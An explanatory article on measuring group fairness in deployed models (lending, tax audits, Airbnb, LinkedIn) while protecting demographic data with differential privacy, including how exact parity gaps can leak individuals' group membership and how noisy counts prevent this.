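# Auditing a deployed model for group fairness with differential privacy

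## What is measured and what differential privacy guarantees

A fairness audit of a machine-learning model compares how the model's decisions fall on different groups of people, such as men and women, or applicants of different races. The operator is the organisation that runs the model, which may be a bank, an employer or an advertising platform. The auditor is whoever measures the disparities, inside the operator or outside it. Operators often run such tests on historical data before release. Once the model is in use, the auditor has to repeat them on real decisions, which requires knowing or estimating each person's group. That information is sensitive, and published totals can reveal it even if nobody outside sees an individual record. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that dates from 2006, limits this leak by adding random noise of a known size. The noise also makes the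 fairness figures less exact, and the size of that loss is much of the practical difficulty.

### The fairness figures

Take an invented lender whose model decided 9,060 loan applications in one quarter. The applicants belong to three groups:

| Group | Applicants | Approvals | Selection rate | Impact ratio against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 4,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 1,000 | 430 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
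| C | 60 | 26 | 0.433 | 0.87 |

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, here an approved loan. The parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates, and the impact ratio divides one by the other. With A as the reference group, the figures for B are:

parity gap = rate(A) − rate(B) = 0.50 − 0.43 = 0.07

impact ratio = rate(B) ÷ rate(A) = 0.43 ÷ 0.50 = 0.86

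A common threshold for the impact ratio is four-fifths, or 0.80. Groups B and C are both above it, but the lender would have to refuse 31 of B's approved applicants to bring B's ratio below 0.80, and only three of C's to do the same for C. Epidemiologists call this ratio relative risk and use it to compare how often an illness occurs in two populations, so an auditor can use their statistical methods. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio* (Shoham and Ligett, 2026) works out the uncertainty in the ratio when privacy noise has been added to the underlying counts.

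Selection rates ignore whether an applicant would have repaid. The equal opportunity gap takes this into account by comparing approval rates only among people who deserved the favourable decision:

equal opportunity gap = Pr(approved | would repay, group A) − Pr(approved | would repay, group B)

A lender cannot compute this directly, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Hospitals can compute it more easily, because they eventually see the outcome for nearly every patient. When the outcome is available, the statistics for parity and equal opportunity are much the same. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, write both criteria as a test of whether the model's average decision over everyone who meets one condition equals its average over everyone who meets another. For group B, the condition is "belongs to B" under parity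 and "belongs to B and would repay" under equal opportunity.

### Why a model that was fair at release may not stay so

Operators update their models, and the people being scored change. An operator can also move a threshold without changing the model. Suppose the lender raises the score needed for approval, and 400 applicants from A and 80 from B have scores between the old cut-off and the new one. Approvals fall to 3,600 for A and 350 for B, and B's impact ratio falls from 0.86 to 0.78.

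A change in the applicants can do the same while model and cut-off both stay put. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, break a group's selection rate into parts:

selection rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Here π is the share of the group who would repay, TPR (the true positive rate) is the approval rate among those people, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the approval rate among everyone else. Suppose the lender's model has a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.25 in both groups. If 50% of A's applicants and 36% of B's would repay, the formula gives the selection rates in the table, 0.50 and 0.43. If a local downturn then cuts B's share to 26%, B's selection rate falls to 0.38 and its impact ratio to 0.76, which is below the four-fifths threshold, but the equal opportunity gap stays at zero.

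Asiaee and Aryan prove more generally that a fixed model that distinguishes good risks from bad will satisfy parity both before and after such a shift only if the shift changes both groups' selection rates by the same amount. Measures based on error rates, such as equal opportunity, do not change. The proof assumes that, within each group, the model's inputs have the same distribution as before among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would not. This assumption is strong, and there is evidence that real populations violate it.

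The longest record comes from surgery. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 2013 data from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. They then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, in a study covering 1.7 million cases. In all three models, the gaps between men and women widened in both accuracy and specificity, which is the share of patients without the complication whom the model correctly clears. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, so it is the kind of measure that should have stayed constant under Asiaee and Aryan's assumption.

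Updating the models did not reliably reduce the gaps between men and women. Recalibration brought the gaps in the readmission model back to near their starting size, helped partly with mortality, and did nothing for the gaps in the pneumonia model. In the pneumonia model, the match between predicted and actual risk had been growing more similar for the two sexes, but recalibration favoured men, who made up nine-tenths of the cases, and undid that improvement.

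There is less evidence from lending. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the parity gap by race ranged from about 0.01 to 0.03 across test years, and the equal opportunity gap from 0.01 to 0.08, although the model's architecture did not change. The largest shifts came in years for which the study simulated a recession, so they are better evidence of what could happen to a lender than of what has happened.

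Drift can occur even when the outputs do not change. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied property-tax assessments in Cook County, Illinois, where the assessor's valuation of a home stays in force until the next reassessment. Cheap homes in the southern suburbs had long been assessed too high relative to their prices. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods there and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. This reduced the bias against cheap homes by nearly a fifth before the assessor changed any values. An audit at the end of that period would have attributed the improvement to the valuation system, although changes in house prices caused it.

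### The definition of differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced the idea, define privacy as a property of the procedure that turns data into published figures. Call the procedure M, and let D and D′ be neighbours, meaning two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible results,

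Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S)

The probabilities come from the noise that M adds. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any result by a factor between 1/e^ε and e^ε. The number ε is the privacy budget. A smaller ε keeps the probabilities under D and D′ closer together and requires more noise.

A given ε limits what an attacker can learn, even one who knows every record in the loan data except one and wants to know whether that applicant belongs to B. Damien Desfontaines's blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* uses this kind of attacker because a bound that holds against so much knowledge also holds against less. By Bayes' rule, a published result can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. An attacker who starts out 50% sure can therefore become at most 1/(1 + e^−ε) sure, the same limit given in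 *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (2021).

| ε | Odds can grow by a factor of | A belief of 50% can rise to | A belief of 10% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 4.5 | 90 | 99% | 91% |

At ε = 0.1, the attacker learns almost nothing. At ε = 1, the attacker's guess can improve but remains uncertain. At ε = 4.5, the guarantee alone no longer prevents the attacker from becoming nearly certain. These are worst cases, and most results will change the attacker's belief by less.

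LinkedIn uses the last value for its members' self-reported race. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) concede in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that it is on the high side for a guarantee standing alone, and they rely on encryption and prompt deletion for much of the protection. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) note in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* that researchers recommend an ε below 1 but practitioners often exceed it. They suggest deciding how far an attacker's odds may grow and then solving for ε. An auditor who will tolerate a doubling of those odds in the loan example needs an ε of at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

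Differential privacy does not hide facts about groups. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, a known smoker. If a study finds that smoking is associated with lung disease, people will conclude that Alice is at risk whether or not she took part, and differential privacy does not try to prevent this. An audit depends on being able to report such facts. The auditor may publish that the lender approves group B's applicants less often than group A's, because this is a fact about the lender and the group.

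### How much noise

The amount of noise depends on sensitivity, the most that one person's record can change the statistic. A single count of approvals has sensitivity 1. The loan data form a table of six counts, approvals and refusals for each of three groups, and the table's sensitivity depends on what "differ in one person's record" means. If it means that one dataset has an extra person, only one count changes, by 1, so the sensitivity is 1. If it means that one person's record replaces another's, the sensitivity is 2, because one count can fall by 1 while another rises by 1, as when an approved applicant from group B replaces one from group A.

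Both definitions are in use, and a procedure that satisfies the first at ε satisfies the second only at 2ε, so the reader needs to know which one a quoted ε refers to. Replacement suits the loan example better because an attacker may well know that someone applied for a loan, and the secret is the person's group. The definition is also stated in terms of people, but a lender's database holds applications. If one person can file three in a quarter, the sensitivity triples unless the auditor keeps only one per person.

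The standard method for a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve that peaks sharply at zero and has density at y proportional to e^(−|y|/b). The auditor sets the scale b to the sensitivity divided by ε. Changing one record then shifts the curve by at most the sensitivity, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The typical size of the noise (its standard deviation) is about 1.4 times b. For the table of six counts, with sensitivity 2, this is roughly 3 people per count at ε = 1 and 28 at ε = 0.1. The noise does not depend on the number of applicants, so an error of 28 hardly matters for A's 4,000 approvals but is larger than C's 26.

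Gaussian noise, from the bell curve, is the main alternative. Its tails thin out so fast that far from the centre the ratio between two shifted curves exceeds any fixed bound, so it cannot meet the definition above. It meets a looser one, which adds a small allowance δ:

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The allowance δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people, because a procedure that picked one of the 9,060 applicants at random and published that person's full record would satisfy the formula with δ = 1/9,060. Accepting this allowance makes it possible to use Gaussian noise, with sensitivity measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. When one person affects many published figures at once, this measure is smaller than the sum of the absolute changes, so less noise is needed.

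### Repeated releases and later calculations

Two properties make the definition workable for audits. The first is composition, which means that privacy budgets add up. If the auditor publishes two results about the same people, each at ε with its own independent noise, the probability of seeing both is the product of the separate probabilities, so the bound becomes e^ε × e^ε, or e^(2ε). Four quarterly audits at ε = 1 therefore give a person whose record is in all of them a total ε of up to 4. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, treat this predictable weakening of protection as something any serious definition of privacy must offer, since older techniques could fail completely once someone combined two releases.

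The other property is immunity to post-processing, which means that no calculation on the noisy counts can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the true data again. The auditor can therefore derive selection rates, parity gaps and impact ratios from one noisy table without using more of the privacy budget. An auditor who compared the noisy ratio with the exact one and withheld results that looked too far off would break the guarantee.

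### Where the noise goes

In the central model, a trusted party holds the true records, computes the exact counts and adds noise to the results. In the local model, noise is added to each person's record before anyone aggregates it, for example through randomised response, which sometimes replaces a person's true group with a random one. People then don't have to trust the party doing the counting with their true answers, but the totals are much noisier for the same ε because every record has its own error. LinkedIn randomises its members' self-reported race in this way before computing anything. Meta adds noise to the aggregated output in its audit of housing advertisements.

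In an audit, the noise protects the people whose treatment the auditor is measuring and leaves the model unchanged. Training with differential privacy instead adds noise to the learning process, which protects the people in the training data and produces a different model. *Eyes Off My Data*, a white paper by Villeneuve, Park and McCullough for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes an audit by Apple, which had let iPhone users store identity cards on their phones. After launch, the company checked whether some groups had more trouble adding their cards, and used differential privacy to protect the demographic data behind the check. In the loan example, the auditor's choice of ε does not change any applicant's decision, but a bad choice can still do harm by hiding a real disparity or suggesting one that is not there.

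## Obtaining group labels for the people the model has judged

The loan table above lists each applicant's group, but many operators do not have that information. US companies that issue credit cards or car loans are not allowed to ask applicants their race, except as a voluntary question for checking their own compliance (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, *Fairness Under Unawareness*, 2018). An operator without labels can invite everyone to state their group, survey a sample, match its records with someone else's, or estimate each person's group from other facts.

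### Asking people

Self-report gives the best labels and lets people choose whether to provide them. Apple used it for the identity-card audit described earlier. Users had to opt in, and the company kept the data for 90 days, according to Villeneuve and colleagues. But few people may answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. LinkedIn has voluntary answers on race from about 6% of its US members.

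Suppose the invented lender emails its question after the decision. In group A, 10% of applicants reply, whatever the outcome. In group B, 10% of approved applicants reply but only 6% of refused ones. The auditor gets 43 replies from approved B applicants and about 34 from refused ones, so B's selection rate appears to be 0.56 when it is really 0.43, and B seems to do better than A. Getting more replies doesn't necessarily correct this selection bias. If reminders doubled every response rate, the auditor would still get 0.56. Asking before the decision helps, but people who fear discrimination may be both less willing to answer and more likely to be refused.

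The usual correction for nonresponse estimates each person's chance of answering and gives more weight to respondents who resemble the people who did not answer. Osoba and colleagues report that when LinkedIn tried this, the corrected figures had the right direction but their size was hard to estimate accurately, and the company would have needed a new correction model for every system it tested.

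Surveying a random sample avoids selection bias only if everyone in the sample answers, and the sample may still be too small. If the lender surveyed a tenth of its applicants, it would reach about 800 people from A, 100 from B and six from C. The margin of error on the gap between A and B would be about 10 percentage points, which is larger than the 7-point gap itself.

### Using someone else's records

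Some public bodies already hold the labels. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied whether the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The IRS does not record race, but North Carolina's voter register does. Matching tax records to the register by name and address gave a self-reported race for about 2.5 million taxpayers, at a match rate of 47%.

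These labels cost little and don't depend on what people think of the operator. But they leave out anyone who isn't registered to vote, and matching misses people who have moved. The researchers reweighted the matched group to resemble the US population, which corrects only for the characteristics they could observe. Matching also requires two organisations to compare lists of named people, which is a privacy problem unless they use secure computation. This is cryptography that gives them a joint result without showing either one the other's data.

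### Estimating race from surname and address

When no labels exist, US auditors usually turn to Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which LinkedIn uses too. It starts from census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname and updates them with the person's place of residence. With two groups, the formula is:

Pr(B | surname, place) = Pr(B | surname) × Pr(place | B) ÷ [Pr(B | surname) × Pr(place | B) + Pr(A | surname) × Pr(place | A)]

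Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 70% belong to group A. She lives in a district that is home to 0.10% of all B's members and 0.02% of all A's. The numerator is 0.30 × 0.0010 = 0.00030. The denominator is that number plus 0.70 × 0.0002 = 0.00014, which makes 0.00044. Her probability of belonging to B is therefore 0.00030 ÷ 0.00044, or 68%.

The multiplication is valid only if, within each group, a person's surname carries no information about where they live. This is often false. A census category such as "Asian" includes Vietnamese and Indian families, who have different surnames and often live in different places. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a remedy by Greengard and Gelman, who replace the separate tables with joint counts of surname and location from state voter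 files.

BISG is still more accurate than surname or address alone. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator that adopted BISG for checking lenders, found this by testing it on mortgage applicants, whose race lenders do record (*Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity*, 2014). One error was that the probabilities added up to 4% more Hispanic applicants than the test group contained, according to Rata Associates' *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026), which quotes the CFPB's report.

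BISG infers race from surname and location, so it is less accurate where groups share surnames and neighbourhoods. The tax study added first names, which distinguish Black Americans better than surnames do. Even so, it gave only 4.4% of taxpayers a probability of 90% or more of being Black, while about 12% of the population is Black. The estimates were also somewhat low among people claiming a tax credit for low earners, and over a quarter of returns lacked a usable first name, surname or location. Osoba and colleagues add that accuracy varies with age and that the census categories are narrow. BISG was designed to estimate race, so an auditor interested in disability needs another source of labels.

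### From probabilities to a disparity

The auditor now has a probability for each applicant and needs a selection rate for each group. One way is to set a threshold and assign everyone above it to a group. At 50%, the threshold Meta uses in its audit of housing advertisements, the applicant above counts as a member of B. At 80% she belongs to neither group and drops out. The other way is to weight, so that she counts as 0.68 of a person in B and 0.32 of a person in A:

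weighted rate(B) = sum of (probability of B × decision) ÷ sum of (probability of B)

where the decision is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.

The two can give very different results. Chen and colleagues imagine a rich neighbourhood with 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one with 30 from A and 70 from B. The auditor knows only where people live. The first two policies in this table are theirs, and the third reverses the second.

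| Lending policy | True gap (A minus B) | Threshold at 50% | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich area, nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approves B 10 points more often than A within each area (A: 70% and 20%) | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Approves B 10 points less often than A within each area (A: 80% and 30%) | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

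The threshold overstates the gap in all three cases. It labels everyone in the rich area as A and everyone in the poor area as B, so it treats a difference between neighbourhoods as a difference between groups. Weighting is exact when neighbours from different groups fare equally. It overstates the gap when members of B do better than their neighbours from A, and understates it when they do worse. The last case is the worrying one for an auditor, because many audits are meant to detect lenders that treat B worse than otherwise similar neighbours.

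Real lending resembles the third policy. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They estimated race from the applicant's census tract (a small district) alone, then compared the results with those from self-reported race. Thresholds overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who are less segregated, weighting gave slightly low estimates, while thresholds gave some that were too high and others that were too low.

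Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left without a group from 6.5% to 63%, and it also increased the overstatement of the gap. The 50% threshold was more accurate here only because two opposite errors partly cancelled, so the result is a poor guide for other lenders. Weighting seems the better default, provided the auditor reports that it probably understates the gap.

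### Why more data does not remove label error

For example, a neighbourhood might have 70 people from A and 30 from B, of whom the lender approved 50. The first two numbers come from the census and the third from the lender's records, but neither source shows how many of the 50 were from B. If none were, A's selection rate is 71% and B's is zero. If all 30 of B's members were approved, B's rate is 100% and A's is 29%. The gap could be anything from 71 points in A's favour to 71 points in B's, and the range would be just as wide with a million times as many people in the same proportions.

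Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that unless the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or the decision, several disparities fit the data equally well, even with infinitely many records. An auditor can get a single estimate only by adding an assumption, such as that neighbours are treated equally. The paper gives formulas for the full range of disparities that the data allow. On a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, with county and income as proxies, the ranges were wide and always included zero, and sampling error added little to their width.

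Sampling error and privacy noise both shrink as the number of applicants grows. With 1,000 applicants from B, sampling error in B's selection rate is about 1.6 points, and Laplace noise at ε = 1 adds about 0.2. With 100,000 applicants, the figures are 0.16 and 0.002. The error from weighting under the third lending policy is 8 points at either size. For a large operator that relies on proxies, the labels are therefore likely to cause much more error than the privacy protection.

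Randomised response also produces wrong labels, but the auditor can correct for them because the auditor sets the error rate and the errors do not depend on the model's decision. With BISG, the auditor needs some true labels to find out how the errors relate to the decisions.

Better proxies narrow the range. Kallus and colleagues also examined a formula for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, using genetic variants that correlate strongly with race as proxies. They found clear evidence that, among patients who needed a high dose, the formula was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others.

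### Combining estimates with a few true labels

The tax study found a way to get a useful range from ordinary proxies. It computed the gap by weighting and again by regression, fitting a straight line to the tax-audit rate as the probability of being Black rises from 0 to 1. The errors of the two methods are:

weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] ÷ Var(B)

regression gap = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] ÷ Var(b)

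Y is 1 if the IRS audits the taxpayer, B is 1 if the taxpayer is Black, and b is the estimated probability that the taxpayer is Black. The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability more often, perhaps because they live in poorer areas. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the two results.

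Among the matched North Carolina voters, both were positive. Across 148 million tax returns for 2014, the estimated gap was 0.81 percentage points with weighting and 1.34 with regression, so the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The 95% confidence interval on the weighted figure was 0.81 to 0.82, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the labels. The range from Kallus and colleagues' method did not establish which group the IRS audited more.

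The conditions can fail. Among taxpayers who did not claim the low earners' credit, the researchers could not confirm the second condition, and the true gap in North Carolina was slightly above the regression's supposed upper limit. The upper limit can also be useless, as under the third lending policy in the table, where regression gives an impossible gap of 135 points.

A small labelled sample is sometimes enough to check the conditions. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) measured disparities in models that predicted voter turnout in six states, using true race for only 1,500 of 150,000 voters in each state. The resulting ranges always contained the true gap, allowing for sampling error, and nearly always showed which group was worse off. They were on average 3.8 times narrower than those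 from Kallus and colleagues' method. This is the most promising approach here for an operator that can survey a sample, but the sample has to be close to random, because a sample of volunteers could make the conditions appear to hold when they don't.

### Using weak proxies on purpose

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, try to do without any true labels. They first show how misleading a single proxy can be. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among US defendants, labels guessed from names gave a disparity of about 0.02 when the true disparity exceeded 0.10.

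Here the proxy hid a disparity, whereas thresholds on mortgage data exaggerated one. The difference lies in how the mistakes relate to the decision. If they are unrelated to it, they simply mix the two groups together, and the measured gap shrinks:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of "A" labels that are wrong − share of "B" labels that are wrong)

If 20% of the people labeled A actually belong to B, and 30% of those labeled B actually belong to A, a 10-point gap between the groups appears as 5 points. Labels inferred from addresses tend to make the gap look larger instead, because addresses also carry information about income.

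The proposed correction estimates the error rates of three proxies from how often they agree and disagree, then uses those rates to correct the measured gap for mislabeling. It requires every proxy to be more accurate than guessing and their mistakes to be independent of one another within each group. On COMPAS, with three name-based classifiers that were right 69% of the time on average, the best version cut the error in the parity gap from 41–51% of its true size to 11–31%. A version that estimated error rates separately for each decision did no better than the uncorrected figure for two of the seven models. Zhu and colleagues attribute its weaker performance to a failure of the independence condition, as one would expect when all three classifiers use the same names. In a second test, on photographs of faces, the correction worked with proxies that were right only 58% of the time, but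 two of the three were simulated to satisfy the condition. The method is therefore better suited to cross-checking than to replacing true labels.

### Whether inferring race is itself an intrusion

Someone who declined to state their race may reasonably object when the operator estimates it anyway. The estimate may be wrong, and a stored list of estimates could later be used for another purpose, such as targeting. Villeneuve and colleagues list miscategorisation and unexpected use among the harms of demographic data, and note that these harms fall hardest on marginalised groups.

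One reply is that an audit never needs to decide which group any individual belongs to. Marc Elliott, one of BISG's creators, made this point in remarks reported by Auto Finance News, saying that the method was designed for comparing large groups and that guessing one person's race is an "inherently harder question." LinkedIn's rule is to assign no member a race, and it deletes its estimates after use. Such a rule allows weighting by probability but not thresholds, which assign people to a race. Because a probability of 97% is close to an assignment, LinkedIn also limits how close to certainty its estimates can get.

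Zhu and colleagues reply that the operator can deliberately use poor proxies. Randomly reversing 40% of a proxy's outputs limits what each output reveals about the person's true group to an ε of about 0.41. This protects people well, but the auditor then depends on the independence condition that failed on COMPAS. More generally, the proxies that most narrow Kallus and colleagues' ranges also reveal the most about individuals.

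Villeneuve and colleagues point out that marginalised communities have themselves argued for collecting demographic data, because discrimination is hard to prove without it. I think this is a good reason to allow group-level estimates under strict limits on storage and use, but it does not replace the missing consent.

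## Why exact fairness figures leak, and how noisy counts protect them

An auditor with group labels can usually publish one exact parity gap, even to several decimal places, with little harm, because the gap is an average over thousands of people. Publishing it becomes dangerous when somebody can get a second gap for the same people under a slightly different model.

### How two parity gaps reveal one person's group

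*Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) studies an arrangement common in finance, in which model developers are not allowed to see race or sex. A separate compliance team holds that information and tells the developers the parity gap of any model they submit. The developers know everything else about the people in the test data, including what each model decides about them.

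Suppose the invented lender works this way, and leave out group C for now. The developers want to know the group of one applicant whom the model refused. They submit the current model, then a second one that makes the same decisions except that it approves this applicant:

gap of the first model = 4,000/8,000 − 430/1,000 = 0.07

gap of the second, if the applicant is in A = 4,001/8,000 − 430/1,000 = 0.070125

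gap of the second, if the applicant is in B = 4,000/8,000 − 431/1,000 = 0.069

The gap rises by 1/8,000 if the applicant is in A and falls by 1/1,000 if the applicant is in B, so the direction of the change reveals the applicant's group. Both models are about equally accurate, so the compliance team would have no obvious reason to be suspicious. A cruder attack needs only one query. If a model approves only that applicant, its gap is positive if the applicant is in A and negative if the applicant is in B.

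Rounding the gap to two decimals would hide the change here, because both results round to 0.07. But developers who can submit many models can still find out whether the target is in B. They approve one more applicant at a time until the rounded gap drops, which shows that the last applicant they added is in B. They then undo that approval and approve the target instead. If the rounded gap drops again, the target is in B too.

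In the published version of their paper, Hamman and colleagues extend the problem to an outside auditing team that holds the group data and tells an institution whether its deployed model is fair. The institution could then learn which groups its customers belong to, which it may have no legal right to ask about.

Other fairness figures leak in similar ways. The equal opportunity gap reveals group membership only for people who deserved the favourable decision. If the auditor publishes the size of the parity gap without its sign, an attacker can still sort everyone into two groups, but can't tell which is which. The attacker can then label both groups if they know one person's group, or know that one group is much smaller.

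### Recovering everyone's group

An attacker can also recover all the groups at once, because the parity gap is a weighted sum of the model's decisions:

parity gap = sum over all applicants of (decision × v)

With approvals again counted as 1 and refusals as 0, v is 1/8,000 for an applicant in A and −1/1,000 for one in B. The developers know the decisions and want to find each applicant's v, and each model they submit gives them one equation. With n applicants, n models are enough as long as no model's decisions are a linear combination of the others'. The developers can produce such models by flipping one applicant's decision at a time. A and B have 9,000 applicants in total, so this takes 9,000 queries.

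If one group is much smaller than the other, the attacker needs far fewer queries, because nearly all the v's are the same and the attacker only has to find the exceptions. Compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing, finds them by looking for the solution that fits the published gaps with the fewest exceptions. Hamman and colleagues show that the number of queries needed is proportional to N log(n/N), where N is the size of the smaller group.

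The proof uses models that decide at random, which a compliance team would notice. The experiments instead used one reasonable trained model and variants made by shifting each of its scores by a random amount of up to 0.1. The variants averaged 86% accuracy. The data covered only the white and Black people in Adult, a public dataset on the incomes of 48,842 people. About 10% of this subset was Black.

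| People in the test data | Exact parity gaps the attacker sees | Groups recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 63% |
| 100 | 40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 100% |

The last column averages the attacker's accuracy over the two groups, so guessing would score 50%. In both test sets, full recovery took about 1.7 times N log(n/N) queries. If that multiple held for the lender, the attacker would need about 3,700 gaps. A very small group makes the attack easier, but the attack can work without one. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, 31% of them women, the attacker recovered everyone's sex with 800 queries.

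Few auditors would answer hundreds of questions about the same people, although an automated testing service for developers might. The attack on a single person is the more realistic threat because it needs only two answers.

### Why minimum group sizes do not prevent this

Many organisations publish a figure only if it covers at least some minimum number of people. This rule prevents the most obvious leaks, such as a selection rate for a group of one. It doesn't help in the example above, where both gaps cover 8,000 people from A and 1,000 from B, because the leak comes from subtracting one large total from another, which is called differencing. Osoba and colleagues list minimum population sizes as only one of LinkedIn's defences against differencing, along with legal approval and bans on certain measurements.

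Airbnb's Project Lighthouse uses a more elaborate version of the same idea to measure whether US hosts accept booking requests less often from guests they perceive as black than from guests they perceive as white. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman et al., 2022) describes the method. Airbnb first makes a table of how many acceptances and rejections each guest has had. It then averages similar guests' figures and drops unusual guests until every row looks the same as at least four others, a property called k-anonymity (here, k = 5). An outside partner records each guest's perceived race from their photo and first name, and encryption prevents Airbnb from linking the answers to named guests.

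If all five guests in a set of identical rows had the same race, anyone who could place a guest in that set would know that guest's race. Airbnb therefore also requires every set to include at least two races, a property called p-sensitivity (here, p = 2). If a set has only one race, Airbnb changes one entry at random.

Both properties describe a single table, but an attacker may have two. Suppose one set contains six guests, four perceived as white and two as black. One of them closes their account, and Airbnb repeats the analysis with the same labels for everyone else, leaving four guests perceived as white and one as black. Both tables satisfy k = 5 and p = 2, but anyone who has seen both and knows who left can tell that the missing guest was perceived as black.

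Airbnb makes this harder by restricting access to the tables and deleting them after 30 days. These precautions are sensible, but they protect people only as long as nobody breaks the rules or keeps a copy. Basu and colleagues considered using differential privacy as a foundation but decided against it. They wanted to prevent an attacker from becoming certain of many users' race. Differential privacy also limits how much an attacker's guesses can improve, but they left that problem for future work. In the example of the six guests, the attacker does become certain, which weakens their argument.

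The blurring also makes effects harder to measure. In simulations with k = 5, it increased the smallest effect Airbnb could reliably detect by up to 20%. When the true improvement was one percentage point, blurring made it look about 3% smaller with k = 5 and 11% smaller with k = 100. Bloomston, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse*, report that the project still relies on both properties. They also report that one real analysis needed at least 200,000 records before the blurred data were good enough.

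For a simple table of acceptances by race, differential privacy would probably reduce accuracy less at that scale. If Airbnb counted at most ten requests per guest, replacing one guest could change the counts by up to 20 in total. At ε = 1, the typical noise would be about 28 requests per count, or 0.3% of a count of 10,000. Analyses with many more columns would be harder because the records would be spread over many small cells.

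Adding noise does not by itself guarantee privacy, so the auditor needs to add an amount that has been proven to protect it. Diffix, a commercial system for querying private databases, added noise to its answers, but researchers still broke it. *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (2022) describes two successful attacks, one of which exploited the noise's dependence on the data.

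### Publishing a noisy table

The standard defence in the central model is to add noise to the counts and calculate every fairness figure from the results. The procedure has four steps:

1. Decide on the groups and outcomes before looking at the data.
2. Count the people in each combination, with one record per person.
3. Add separate Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to every count, including any that are zero.
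4. Calculate rates, gaps and ratios from the noisy counts alone.

The first and third steps matter because an empty cell can also reveal something. If the auditor omitted groups with no applicants, a group's first appearance in the table would show that one of its members had applied.

The 2 in 2/ε is the table's sensitivity when one record replaces another. Suppose an approved applicant had been in A instead of B:

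| Cell | Actual data | With one applicant moved |
|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 4,000 | 4,001 |
| A, refused | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| B, approved | 430 | 429 |
| B, refused | 570 | 570 |

Replacing one applicant changes at most two counts by one each, even if the decision changes as well, because it takes one person out of one cell and puts one into another. At this noise scale, each changed count can multiply the probability of a result by at most e^(ε/2), so the two together multiply it by at most e^ε. Shoham and Ligett (2025), in *Differentially private ratio statistics*, use the same scale so that their results also hold when a person can move between any two cells.

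A more detailed table needs no more noise per cell. If the auditor also split applicants by region, replacing one person would still change only two counts. But the counts would be smaller, so the same noise would be larger relative to each one, and a national figure summed from them would include the noise from every region.

The same noise scale works when group membership is estimated. An applicant who is 68% likely to be in B adds 0.68 to one of B's counts and 0.32 to one of A's. Every applicant's contributions sum to one, so replacing one applicant with another still changes the counts by at most two in total.

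### When half the noise is enough

Some analyses can use noise of scale 1/ε. In their later paper on confidence intervals, Shoham and Ligett treat the sizes of the two groups as public and protect only each person's outcome. This suits a clinical trial, where the number of patients who took the drug can be public but who fell ill must stay private. Changing one patient's outcome changes one count of illnesses by one.

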